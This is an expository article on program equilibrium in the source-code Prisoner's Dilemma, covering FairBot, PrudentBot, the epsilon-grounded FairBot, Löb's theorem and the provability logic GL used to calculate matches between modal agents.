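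One of the theories can also be much weaker than PA. Suppose T₁ is PA and T₂ is Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction but can prove the result of any computation that halts. If FairBot₁ cooperates, its search halts, so Robinson arithmetic proves that it cooperates. PA proves this implication, A → □₂A. FairBot₂'s code gives □₂A → B, so PA proves A → B. FairBot₁'s code gives □B → A, so PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B. FairBot₁ finds that proof and cooperates. FairBot₂ finds a proof in Robinson arithmetic that traces FairBot₁'s successful search, so it cooperates too.

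The argument can fail even when the two programs accept proofs of exactly the same sentences. A cautious programmer might write a FairBot that goes through candidate proofs in order and accepts a PA proof of φ only if no earlier string is a PA proof of ¬φ. J. Barkley Rosser used this device in 1936 to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Since PA is consistent, the extra test never rejects a valid proof. But no consistent theory S containing PA can prove that the program accepts a proof of everything S proves. S can prove that the program never accepts a proof of 0 = 1, because a proof of 0 ≠ 1 comes earlier in the list. If S could prove both, it would prove that S does not prove 0 = 1, which is its own consistency.

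Without line 3, the definition of FairBot no longer determines whether the cautious FairBot cooperates with its copy. Let A be the sentence that it does. Then A is equivalent to "the cautious search accepts a proof of A". The true sentence 0 = 0 is equivalent in PA to the statement that the cautious search accepts a proof of it. The false sentence 0 = 1 has the same property, because PA proves that the cautious search never accepts a proof of 0 = 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection therefore both satisfy the definition. Which one occurs must depend on other details of the code, such as the order in which the program lists proofs.

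Consistency matters more when a program cooperates because a proof search has failed. *Yet More Modal Combat* proposes such a program, designed to defect against CooperateBot. The program uses a weak theory W and a stronger theory V. It cooperates if V proves that the opponent cooperates with it but W does not, and otherwise it defects.

A commenter showed that this program can cooperate with a FairBot over a theory T only if T proves that W is consistent. If the program cooperates, V has proved that the FairBot cooperates, and since V is sound, it does. T must then have proved that the program cooperates, and therefore that the search in W failed. The search would have succeeded if W were inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, so T has also proved that W is consistent. If W and T are both PA, T can't prove this, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and both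 programs defect.

### A FairBot and a program that simulates its opponent

Some programs that cooperate with their copies run the opponent's code instead of searching for proofs. Levine lists these as a third family, after CliqueBot and the proof-based FairBot. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asks whether such a program also cooperates with proof-based ones. His example is the ε-grounded FairBot, which he introduced in 2019. With a small probability ε it cooperates. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program with this FairBot's code as input and copies the result.

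Randomness prevents the two programs from simulating each other forever. When two ε-grounded FairBots meet, each simulation has probability ε of ending the chain with C, so a chain contains 1/ε calls on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. Every earlier call copies that C, so both programs cooperate.

The ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. With the payoffs used here, DefectBot gets 3ε on average against it, so switching to DefectBot is not profitable as long as 3ε ≤ 2. Oesterheld's payoffs are each higher by 1 and give the same limit, ε ≤ 2/3.

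Let A be the sentence that the proof-based FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded one, and let B be the sentence that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with the proof-based one. Oesterheld's proof has four steps.

1. PA ⊢ □B → A, from the code of the proof-based FairBot.
2. PA ⊢ A → B, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies a program that cooperates.
3. PA ⊢ □B → B, from steps 1 and 2.
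4. PA ⊢ B, by Löb's theorem.

The proof-based FairBot finds the proof of B and cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates. Oesterheld observes that facing a program that copies its opponent is like facing a copy of oneself.

Because PA has no built-in notion of chance, Oesterheld gives each program an infinite string of random bits as an extra input. If ε is 1/2ⁿ, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright when the first n bits are all 0. B is then the statement that this FairBot cooperates for every string, and PA can prove B by treating the strings that begin with n zeros separately from the rest.

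Oesterheld also treats the proof-based FairBot's search as unlimited and relies on Critch's earlier result that two FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate. In this match a proof exists, so the search ends. With a limit, the outcome would depend on whether the limit is long enough for this proof, whose length the note does not calculate.

Oesterheld's main theorem covers four programs: the proof-based FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, PrudentBot, and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Any two of them cooperate and form a program equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and PrudentBot accepts some uncertainty. The original PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld therefore lets PrudentBot require a proof that this probability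 is at least a threshold θ. If θ ≤ 1 − ε, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates only with probability ε.

CliqueBot does not cooperate with any of the four, because none of them has its source code. Oesterheld finds the theorem "reassuring", because it means that players can cooperate without first agreeing on a method. The theorem covers four particular programs, and in his proofs the FairBot always searches in PA. The same four steps work for a FairBot over any theory that contains PA and for which Löb's theorem holds. The ε-grounded FairBot does not search for proofs, so it and the proof-searching FairBot need no common theory S, and even the FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) cooperates with it.

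## PrudentBot: defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that defects against CooperateBot but still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. LaVictoire's earlier attempt, Masquerade, came close but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found a better program, PrudentBot, only after Barasz and Herreshoff had written software that computes the result of a match between two proof-based programs.

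### Should a program defect against CooperateBot?

The paper considers the objection that cooperating with those who blindly trust you seems virtuous. It replies that this intuition comes from picturing CooperateBot as a person, and offers a counterexample in which someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus also has a "choice", since it could mutate and put its host in hospital, where it might start a larger outbreak. Cold viruses very rarely do this, whatever their hosts do. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return.

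Barasz and colleagues call the example a joke but draw a serious point from it. Things in the world are not labeled as agents or non-agents, and almost anything that ignores your decision can be described as a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. In the forum announcement of their paper, LaVictoire wrote that programs should not make concessions "to rocks that happened not to fall on them".

The argument has two limits. A player who cares about CooperateBot's welfare may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting it, but then the payoffs are no longer those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A virus that could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly would not be a CooperateBot, so negotiating with it might make sense.

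In the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld argues for cooperating with CooperateBot. An opponent written by someone who understands source-code games is unlikely to be a plain CooperateBot. It may come from a series of programs that starts with CooperateBot, in which each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the one before it. If a player picks a program from this series at random, an opponent reading CooperateBot's code cannot tell whether the match is real or a simulation run by a later program. Defecting might gain a point if the match is real, but if it is a simulation, defecting would lose the cooperation of the program running it.

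A commenter on the forum announcement had described the same kind of series in 2013. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level simulates its opponent against the level below and copies what the opponent does there. PrudentBot defects against level 0, so level 1 defects against PrudentBot, and both players defect at every level from 1 up. FairBot gets 2 at every level. If a fraction q of the opponents are CooperateBots and the rest come from higher levels, PrudentBot gets 3q on average, so it does better than FairBot only if q is more than 2/3.

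The reply in the thread was that CooperateBots occur naturally and such simulators do not, so defecting is right unless the simulators are more common. Filan made a similar point about a water bottle, which nobody built to test how a program treats water bottles. He added that people who enter real tournaments do submit bad programs, which one would like to exploit. Oesterheld agreed about tournaments, guessing that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful. The two sides agree on the payoffs but disagree about which opponents a program should expect to meet, which the rules of the game don't settle.

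### What PrudentBot checks

PrudentBot makes two searches and cooperates only if both succeed:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves [X(PrudentBot) = C]
    and PA+1 proves [X(DefectBot) = D]:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

The cooperation check is the same as FairBot's. The DefectBot check looks for evidence that the opponent does not cooperate with everybody. Because PA+1 adds only the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA, it proves a sentence φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ. PrudentBot's rule can therefore be written with PA's box alone:

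[PrudentBot(X) = C] ↔ □[X(PrudentBot) = C] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → [X(DefectBot) = D]).

PrudentBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, for the same reason as FairBot, and the DefectBot check can only make it defect more often.

PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because its cooperation check fails, as FairBot's does. PA+1 can prove that both bots defect against DefectBot, and PrudentBot's matches with FairBot and with its own copy depend on these proofs.

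Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's cooperation check succeeds at once. The DefectBot check requires a PA+1 proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 proves that CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it could prove the opposite only if it were inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore defects and gets 3, and PA+2 proves that it defects.

**Against FairBot.** FairBot's defection against DefectBot is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so PA+1 proves it. PA can verify that PA+1 has this proof, so for this opponent PA proves that the DefectBot check succeeds. Only the cooperation check is left:

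1. PA ⊢ [PrudentBot(FairBot) = C] ↔ □[FairBot(PrudentBot) = C].
2. PA ⊢ [FairBot(PrudentBot) = C] ↔ □[PrudentBot(FairBot) = C], from FairBot's code.

These two lines form the Löbian circle, so PA proves that both programs cooperate, and they do.

**Against its own copy.** PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify this proof as well. The DefectBot check again drops out, which leaves

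PA ⊢ [PrudentBot(PrudentBot) = C] ↔ □[PrudentBot(PrudentBot) = C].

PA proves by Löb's theorem that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy. Two PrudentBots form a program equilibrium for the same reason that two FairBots do, and so do a PrudentBot and a FairBot.

### Why the DefectBot check uses PA+1

CooperateBot and DefectBot always act the same way, whatever their opponent, so PA can prove what they do. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. PA cannot prove that this search fails, because that would prove PA's own consistency, but PA+1 can.

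Using PA for both of PrudentBot's checks causes a problem. This variant can cooperate with its copy only if PA proves that the copy defects against DefectBot.

1. By Q's code, Q cooperates with DefectBot exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates with Q and PA proves that DefectBot defects against DefectBot.
2. PA does prove that DefectBot defects against DefectBot, and it could prove that DefectBot cooperates with Q only if it were inconsistent. So PA ⊢ [Q(DefectBot) = C] ↔ □⊥.
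3. A PA proof of [Q(DefectBot) = D] would therefore give a PA proof of ¬□⊥, which does not exist.

The DefectBot check fails, so Q defects against its copy. Q also defects against FairBot, because FairBot's defection against DefectBot is also equivalent to ¬□⊥. FairBot finds no proof that Q cooperates, since Q does not, so it defects too.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If a program instead defected whenever it found a proof that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, it and FairBot would defect against each other. FairBot passes this check, because no such proof exists. But FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent does, and here PA would have to prove that the program's search for a proof fails. PA cannot prove this, so FairBot defects, and the other program does too.

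A reply under the forum announcement gives the general rule that the only action PA can prove a program takes is the one it would take if all its searches succeeded. PrudentBot would cooperate in that case, because a successful DefectBot check counts in favour of cooperating. Any program that defects when some search succeeds loses FairBot's cooperation, however unlikely that search is to succeed.

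One commenter ran into this problem with a program that does not refer to DefectBot. It defects if PA proves a contradiction. Otherwise it cooperates if PA proves that its action and the opponent's are the same, and defects if not. It is unexploitable, cooperates with its copy and defects against CooperateBot. But FairBot defects against it, because PA cannot prove that the search for a contradiction fails. The commenter thought the fault might lie with FairBot, because if PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone and defecting against it would be correct. On this view, FairBot defects against the program for handling that case correctly. Another participant replied that a good decision theory should still end up cooperating with FairBot, but promised to think about it more.

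### Stronger theories for the DefectBot check

The theory used for the DefectBot check can be much stronger than PA+1. Barasz and colleagues note that a higher PA+n lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without loss of safety. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 defects against DefectBot only because PA+1 is consistent, which PA+1 itself cannot prove. The original PrudentBot therefore defects against this FairBot, while a PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for the DefectBot check cooperates with it.

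Using a stronger theory for the DefectBot check is safe because only the cooperation check protects PrudentBot from exploitation. If the stronger theory were inconsistent, the DefectBot check would always succeed, and PrudentBot would act like FairBot.

Let PrudentBot(a, b) be the version that searches for proofs in PA+a for the cooperation check and in PA+b for the DefectBot check. The original is PrudentBot(0, 1). PrudentBot(a, b) defects against DefectBot exactly when PA+a is consistent, and proving that consistency takes PA+(a+1). So PrudentBot(a, b) and PrudentBot(c, d) cooperate if and only if b > c and d > a. A coauthor stated this condition in the thread, after first answering that PrudentBots with theories of different strength always cooperate.

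PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2) therefore defect against each other, although each cooperates with its own copy. PrudentBot(0, 100) cooperates with both PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(99, 1000). The advice in the thread was to use PA for the cooperation check and PA+N, with N large, for the DefectBot check. A commenter suggested going further, to set theory with additional axioms. The reply was that this would be better in practice, but the program's rule could no longer be written with PA's box.

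### Is DefectBot the right test?

PrudentBot checks whether the opponent defects against DefectBot, but its player needs to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected. The answers can differ, as they do for a program that defects only when its input is the exact text of DefectBot. PA proves that this program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates and gets 2, although it could have defected and got 3. In a discussion with Filan, Oesterheld called the check "hacky" and described it as a test for particular kinds of CooperateBot.

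Filan suggested a direct test: if PA proves that the opponent cooperates when the program defects, the program defects. Oesterheld at first thought this might work, then saw that to prove such a program cooperates, an opponent has to prove that this first proof search fails. The thread under the 2013 announcement contains nearly the same proposal, with a reply that FairBot defects against it.

A comment under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a forum post about another way to prove mutual cooperation, also objects to the choice of DefectBot. In reply, the post's author sketched a PrudentBot that examines only its actual opponent. It would cooperate if a proof of its own cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate and a proof of its own defection would lead the opponent to defect. He later decided that the idea failed, because a FairBot faced with a proof that its opponent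 defects will itself defect only if the theory is consistent, and the program would have to establish this inside its own search. He said this gave him some intuition for why the original PrudentBot needs PA+1.

The difficulty extends beyond these proposals. Barasz and colleagues prove that, within a large class of proof-based programs, any program that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot must include some check involving a third party.

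### A weak theory and a strong theory

*Yet More Modal Combat* drops the third party and gives up cooperation with FairBot. Its program cooperates if a strong theory V proves that the opponent cooperates with it but a weak theory W does not prove this. The idea is that CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove, while that of an opponent that reasons about the program is harder.

The post criticizes PrudentBot for considering a situation that never occurs, in which its opponent plays against DefectBot. If the players were physical computers, an opponent might notice that DefectBot had replaced PrudentBot and react to that instead of playing the game. A commenter replied that this does not happen in the formal model, where [X(DefectBot) = D] is only a statement about what X returns on a different input.

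Take W to be PA and V to be PA+1, the post's first example, and let E be the sentence that the program cooperates with its copy. The program does cooperate with its copy, by the following argument:

1. From the code, PA ⊢ E → ¬□E, since the program cooperates only if PA does not prove that the opponent does.
2. If PA proved E, it would also prove □E and, by step 1, ¬□E, which is a contradiction. PA can carry out this argument, so PA ⊢ □E → □⊥.
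3. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom, so PA+1 ⊢ ¬□E, and the search in W provably fails.
4. In PA+1, the program's rule therefore reduces to FairBot's: if PA+1 proves E, then E.
5. By Löb's theorem for PA+1, PA+1 proves E.

The post also claims that the program cooperates with some FairBots. Such a FairBot would have to use a theory that proves the consistency of W, but even that isn't enough. When a FairBot cooperates, its search has found a proof, and even Robinson arithmetic, the weakest theory the post suggests for W, can confirm this by checking the proof. W therefore proves that the FairBot cooperates, and the program defects. A FairBot over a sound theory never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so both players defect and get 0. PrudentBot also cooperates only when its searches succeed, which W can confirm in the same way, so the program and PrudentBot defect against each other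 too.

The table gives each program's payoff against six opponents, with W = PA and V = PA+1. One of the last two opponents defects only against DefectBot's exact text. The other cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1, and PA cannot prove that it cooperates.

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot | PrudentBot with PA for both checks | Weak-and-strong program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
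| DefectBot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Its own copy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects only against DefectBot's text | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The weak-and-strong program does better than PrudentBot against the fifth opponent, whose cooperation is easy to prove. It does worse against the sixth, because it treats a fact that PA cannot prove as a sign that the opponent is reasoning about it. One commenter thought the design had "gone too far" in defecting against programs that obviously cooperate.

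If W proved nothing, the program would be a FairBot. The post suggests a version between these extremes, which searches the same theory twice, once with a short limit on proof length and once with a long one. A proof that a FairBot's search succeeded could then exceed the short limit, so the argument that the two programs must defect no longer applies.

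## Modal agents: how the outcome of a match is calculated

Each match so far needed its own argument. Barasz and colleagues gave a general method for calculating the outcome of matches between *modal agents*, a class of programs that includes CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. One writes each program's rule as a formula in a logic of provability, then fills in a row of Cs and Ds for each player. The method needs no search for proofs and always gives an answer.

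### The logic GL

The logic is called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, which stand for arbitrary sentences, the constants ⊤ (true) and ⊥ (a contradiction), the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and the box. GL has no numbers and no quantifiers ("for all", "there is"). Its axioms are all formulas of these forms:

1. the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, such as □p ∨ ¬□p;
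2. □(p → q) → (□p → □q);
3. □(□p → p) → □p, which is Löb's theorem as an axiom.

There are two rules. From φ and φ → ψ one may infer ψ, and from φ one may infer □φ.

The second axiom and the second rule correspond to two of the three derivability conditions. The third, □p → □□p, follows from Löb's axiom. Let q stand for p ∧ □p. Since □q implies □p, the formula p → (□q → q) is a theorem. Putting this formula inside a box and distributing the box gives □p → □(□q → q). Löb's axiom then gives □p → □q, and □q implies □□p.

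To turn a formula of GL into a sentence of arithmetic, one replaces each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and interprets □ as "PA proves". GL is *arithmetically sound*, meaning that if GL proves a formula, then PA proves every sentence obtained from it this way. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved the converse, *arithmetical completeness*, which says that if PA proves every such sentence, then GL proves the formula. PA can prove some of these sentences even when GL does not prove the formula. For example, replacing p in □p → p with 0 = 0 gives a theorem of PA, but replacing it with ⊥ gives ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent and which PA cannot prove. So □p → p is not a theorem of GL.

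Completeness means that GL proves every general law of provability that its language can express and PA can prove. The forum post *A primer on provability logic* concludes that one need not memorise the axioms, because one can find out whether GL proves a formula by arguing about PA. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) gives a Lean proof of Solovay's theorem. The results below on modal agents need only soundness.

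### Modal agents and their rank

A program X is a modal agent if there are a formula φ of GL and a fixed list of simpler modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

[X(Z) = C] ↔ φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …, [Z(Yₙ) = C]).

X's action therefore depends on what the opponent does against X and against the agents on the list. The formula must be *fully modalized*, meaning that every letter in it occurs inside a box. X can cooperate because PA proves that the opponent cooperates, but not simply because the opponent cooperates. This excludes a program that runs its opponent's code and copies the result.

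An agent's *rank* measures how far its rule depends on other agents. An agent of rank 0 has an empty list, so its rule concerns only how the opponent acts against the agent itself. An agent of rank k may refer only to agents of rank below k. Without this restriction, X's rule could refer to Y while Y's rule referred to X. Barasz and colleagues compare the restriction to Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which similarly blocks circular definitions in set theory.

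In the following table, p means that the opponent cooperates with the program itself, and q means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot.

| Program | Formula | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

The box for provability in PA is also enough to describe programs that search for proofs in stronger theories, as PrudentBot does in its second check. For example, a FairBot that searches in PA+1 has the formula □(¬□⊥ → p).

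A rule may also refer to the agent's own action. For example, Slepnev's program from 2010 has the rule a ↔ □(a ↔ p), where a means that the program itself cooperates. Barasz and colleagues prove that such self-reference adds no new agents, because one can always eliminate a from the right-hand side. Here the result is a ↔ □p, which is FairBot's rule. *Is there only one FairBot?* also notes this equivalence.

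### Why a match has exactly one outcome

When two modal agents play each other, each one's formula contains the other's action, which gives a pair of equations. Two programs that simply copy each other have the equations a ↔ b and b ↔ a, which hold whether both cooperate or both defect. Modal agents cannot produce this pair, because their formulas contain the opponent's action only inside a box.

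With boxes, there is always exactly one solution. The *fixed-point theorem* for GL concerns equations of the form p ↔ φ(p), in which every p on the right-hand side is inside a box. It provides a formula ψ that does not contain p and that solves the equation, so that GL proves ψ ↔ φ(ψ). There is also a procedure for computing ψ. Some examples are:

| Equation | Solution | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
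| p ↔ □p | ⊤ | Henkin's sentence; FairBot against its copy |
| p ↔ ¬□p | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's sentence |
| p ↔ □¬p | □⊥ | a program that cooperates if it proves that its copy defects |
| p ↔ (□p → q) | □q → q | the sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem |

The theorem's uniqueness clause applies to all sentences of arithmetic, including those that no formula of GL expresses. If PA proves both ψ ↔ φ(ψ) and ψ′ ↔ φ(ψ′), then it also proves ψ ↔ ψ′.

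Uniqueness follows from Löb's theorem. If PA proves that two fixed points ψ and ψ′ are equivalent, then exchanging one for the other inside a box makes no difference, so φ(ψ) and φ(ψ′) are equivalent, and therefore so are ψ and ψ′. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □(ψ ↔ ψ′) → (ψ ↔ ψ′), and Löb's theorem gives ψ ↔ ψ′. The argument uses the derivability conditions, which Rosser's cautious proof search does not satisfy, and that is why the definition of the cautious FairBot left its action against its copy open.

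For two agents X and Y of rank 0, let a be the sentence that X cooperates with Y and b the sentence that Y cooperates with X. Their rules give

- PA ⊢ a ↔ φ_X(b),
- PA ⊢ b ↔ φ_Y(a).

Substituting the second line into the first gives a ↔ φ_X(φ_Y(a)), in which a appears only inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem provides a formula ψ with no letters that solves this equation, and by uniqueness PA proves a ↔ ψ. For two FairBots the equation is a ↔ □□a, and its solution is ⊤.

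Agents of higher rank require several such steps. PrudentBot's action against FairBot depends partly on FairBot's action against DefectBot, so that match must be solved first. Each step replaces an agent with one of lower rank, so the process ends. Barasz and colleagues conclude that the actions of two modal agents against each other depend only on their formulas. The programming language, variable names and the order in which a program lists proofs have no effect.

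### The chain of worlds

Logicians often study modal formulas by assigning them a truth value at each of several "worlds", a method named after Saul Kripke. In general the worlds of GL can form a branching tree. A formula without letters needs only a single chain, with worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. There are two rules:

- ⊤ holds at every world, ⊥ holds at none, and "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" have their usual meaning within each world.
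- □φ holds at world n if φ holds at every world with a number lower than n.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed formula holds there, including □⊥. At world 1, □⊥ fails, because ⊥ fails at world 0. The formula □□⊥ holds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 on.

Löb's axiom holds on this chain by ordinary induction. Suppose □φ → φ holds at every world below n. At world 0, □φ holds automatically because no worlds lie below it, so φ holds. Since φ holds at world 0, □φ holds at world 1, and therefore φ does too. Repeating this step shows that φ holds at every world below n, which means that □φ holds at n.

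To calculate a match, one writes a row for each program's action and fills it in from left to right, starting at world 0. Every letter in the two rules is inside a box, so an action at world n depends only on actions at lower worlds, which are already in the table. The calculation is therefore not circular, even though the rules refer to each other.

When FairBot plays FairBot, both rules are □p. At world 0 both boxes hold, so both programs cooperate. At every later world, each box holds because the other program cooperated at all earlier worlds, so both cooperate again.

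Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at world 0, because every statement of the form □φ is true there. DefectBot defects at world 0, so □p is false from world 1 on, and FairBot defects at those worlds.

The match between PrudentBot and FairBot depends on how FairBot plays against DefectBot, because PrudentBot's formula includes the check □(¬□⊥ → ¬q). FairBot's row against DefectBot is C, D, D and so on. The formula inside the box holds at world 0, because ¬□⊥ fails there, and from world 1 on, because FairBot defects against DefectBot. The box therefore holds everywhere, so both programs' formulas reduce to □p and both cooperate at every world. Without the condition ¬□⊥, FairBot's C at world 0 would make the DefectBot check fail from world 1 on, which is why PrudentBot needs PA+1.

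**PrudentBot against CooperateBot.** CooperateBot cooperates at every world, so □p always holds. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬q again holds at world 0, but it fails at world 1, where ¬□⊥ holds and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. Therefore □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) holds at worlds 0 and 1 and fails from world 2 on.

| Match (action of the program named first) | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and up | Real action | First theory that proves it |
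|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C | PA |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C | C | PA |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D | D | PA+2 |

The real action is the one that persists from some world on.

The row always becomes constant. If a boxed formula is false at one world, it is false at all later worlds, so each box in the two programs' rules can change value at most once. Once every box has the same value at two neighbouring worlds, all later worlds will be the same. The number of worlds to calculate is therefore at most one more than the number of boxes.

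*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, a forum post, interprets the worlds as successive days of a repeated game, although the programs actually act only once. "The opponent provably cooperates" becomes "the opponent has cooperated on every earlier day". FairBot then cooperates from day 0 until the opponent defects, after which it defects forever. It is less forgiving than the strategy Tit-for-Tat, which looks only at the previous day. PrudentBot also requires the opponent to have defected against DefectBot on every earlier day except day 0. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot on day 1, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot from day 2.

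### What the worlds mean

The chain is useful because it agrees with arithmetic. If a formula φ without letters first fails at world m, then □φ holds at worlds 0 to m and fails afterwards. The formula with m + 1 boxes in front of ⊥ holds at exactly the same worlds, and GL proves the two equivalent. Replacing boxed formulas in this way, innermost first, turns any formula without letters into a combination of ⊤, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, joined by "and", "or" and "not".

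If PA is sound, it proves no false sentence. It doesn't prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. It therefore doesn't prove □⊥ either, so □□⊥ is false, and so on. Each of these formulas also fails from some world on, so a Boolean combination of them is true in arithmetic exactly when it holds from some world on. The value that persists is therefore the agent's real action.

World n describes a hypothetical situation in which PA+n is inconsistent but every weaker theory in the sequence is consistent. At world 0, PA itself is inconsistent, so every search for a proof succeeds. At world 1, PA is consistent and PA+1 is not. In reality all the theories are consistent, so none of these worlds is the real one, but each formula has its real truth value at all sufficiently high worlds.

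PA+n proves a formula without letters exactly when the formula holds at world n and every higher world. PA+n is PA with the added axiom ¬□…□⊥, with n boxes, so it proves φ if and only if PA proves that this axiom implies φ. The axiom holds exactly at world n and every higher world, so φ must hold at those worlds. For PA itself, n is 0, so φ must hold at every world.

This explains why the only action PA can prove a program takes is the one it would take if all its searches succeeded, since they all succeed at world 0. For example, the variant of PrudentBot that defects if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot has the formula □p ∧ ¬□q. At world 0, □q holds and the variant defects, so FairBot defects against it from world 1 on.

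Every row settles, so for any match between modal agents, some PA+n proves the outcome. This is not true of all programs that are formulas of arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues mention the theory PA+ω, which combines all the theories PA+n. If a program cooperates exactly when PA+ω is consistent, no PA+n can prove what it does.

### Modal agents respond only to behaviour

FairBot takes the same action against any two behaviourally equivalent programs Y and Z, meaning programs that PA proves act alike against each opponent. Barasz and colleagues prove that the same is true of every modal agent X. The formula φ([Y(X) = C], [Y(Y₁) = C], …) gives X's action against Y, and φ([Z(X) = C], [Z(Y₁) = C], …) gives its action against Z. PA proves that the corresponding sentences in the two formulas are equivalent. If PA proves α ↔ β, then by the derivability conditions it also proves □α ↔ □β, so one can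 replace α with β even inside nested boxes. PA therefore proves that X acts the same way against Y and Z.

Two programs can always take the same actions without being behaviourally equivalent. The program that cooperates unless PA proves 0 = 1 always cooperates, as CooperateBot does, but its formula is ¬□⊥ and its row is D, C, C and so on. FairBot defects against it because of the D at world 0. A modal agent's action depends on the opponent's behaviour at all worlds, including those that describe hypothetical situations.

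CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent. Suppose a copy of CliqueBot has an extra instruction that does nothing, but still compares its opponents with the original's text. The two programs are behaviourally equivalent, because both cooperate with the original CliqueBot and with nobody else. But the original cooperates with itself and defects against the altered copy, which cooperates and gets −1. A modal agent would treat the two opponents the same way.

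The altered copy must keep the old stored text. Two CliqueBots that each store their own text, such as the ones with different variable names, are not behaviourally equivalent, because each cooperates only with itself.

### Why rank 0 is not enough

PrudentBot needs to test how its opponent treats a third program in order to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that modal agents of rank 0, which have no such test, cannot do the same. If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

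Let φ be X's formula, and let A be the sentence that X cooperates with FairBot.

1. CooperateBot always cooperates, so PA ⊢ [X(CooperateBot) = C] ↔ φ(⊤).
2. FairBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves A, so PA ⊢ A ↔ φ(□A).
3. PA proves A by assumption, so it also proves □A, and therefore PA ⊢ □A ↔ ⊤.
4. Replacing □A with ⊤ in step 2 gives PA ⊢ A ↔ φ(⊤).
5. By steps 1 and 4, PA ⊢ A ↔ [X(CooperateBot) = C]. Since PA proves A, it proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

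The only information an agent of rank 0 has about its opponent is how the opponent acts against it at each world. If a rank 0 agent X cooperates with FairBot at every world, FairBot also cooperates with X at every world, as CooperateBot does, so X can't distinguish the two. An agent that also uses its opponent's action against DefectBot can distinguish them, because FairBot defects against DefectBot from world 1 on and CooperateBot never does.

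The theorem assumes that X's cooperation is provable. This does not rule out any case of mutual cooperation with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates. If an agent of rank 0 cooperated with FairBot without PA proving that it does, FairBot would defect and the agent would get −1.

An agent of rank 0 can still cooperate with its own copy and defect against CooperateBot. The program from *Yet More Modal Combat* does both when its strong theory is PA+1 and its weak theory is PA. Its formula is then □(¬□⊥ → p) ∧ ¬□p, and its row against its copy is D, C, C and so on. At world 0, □p holds, so the program defects. At every later world, □p fails because of that D and the first part of the formula holds, so the program cooperates. Against CooperateBot, □p holds at every world, so the program always defects.

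### Programs that check the results

Barasz and Herreshoff published software that calculates what two modal agents do against each other, in a GitHub repository called klao/provability. Barasz and colleagues used it as an additional check on the results in their paper. *A primer on provability logic* reports that the software was efficient enough for all the paper's examples.

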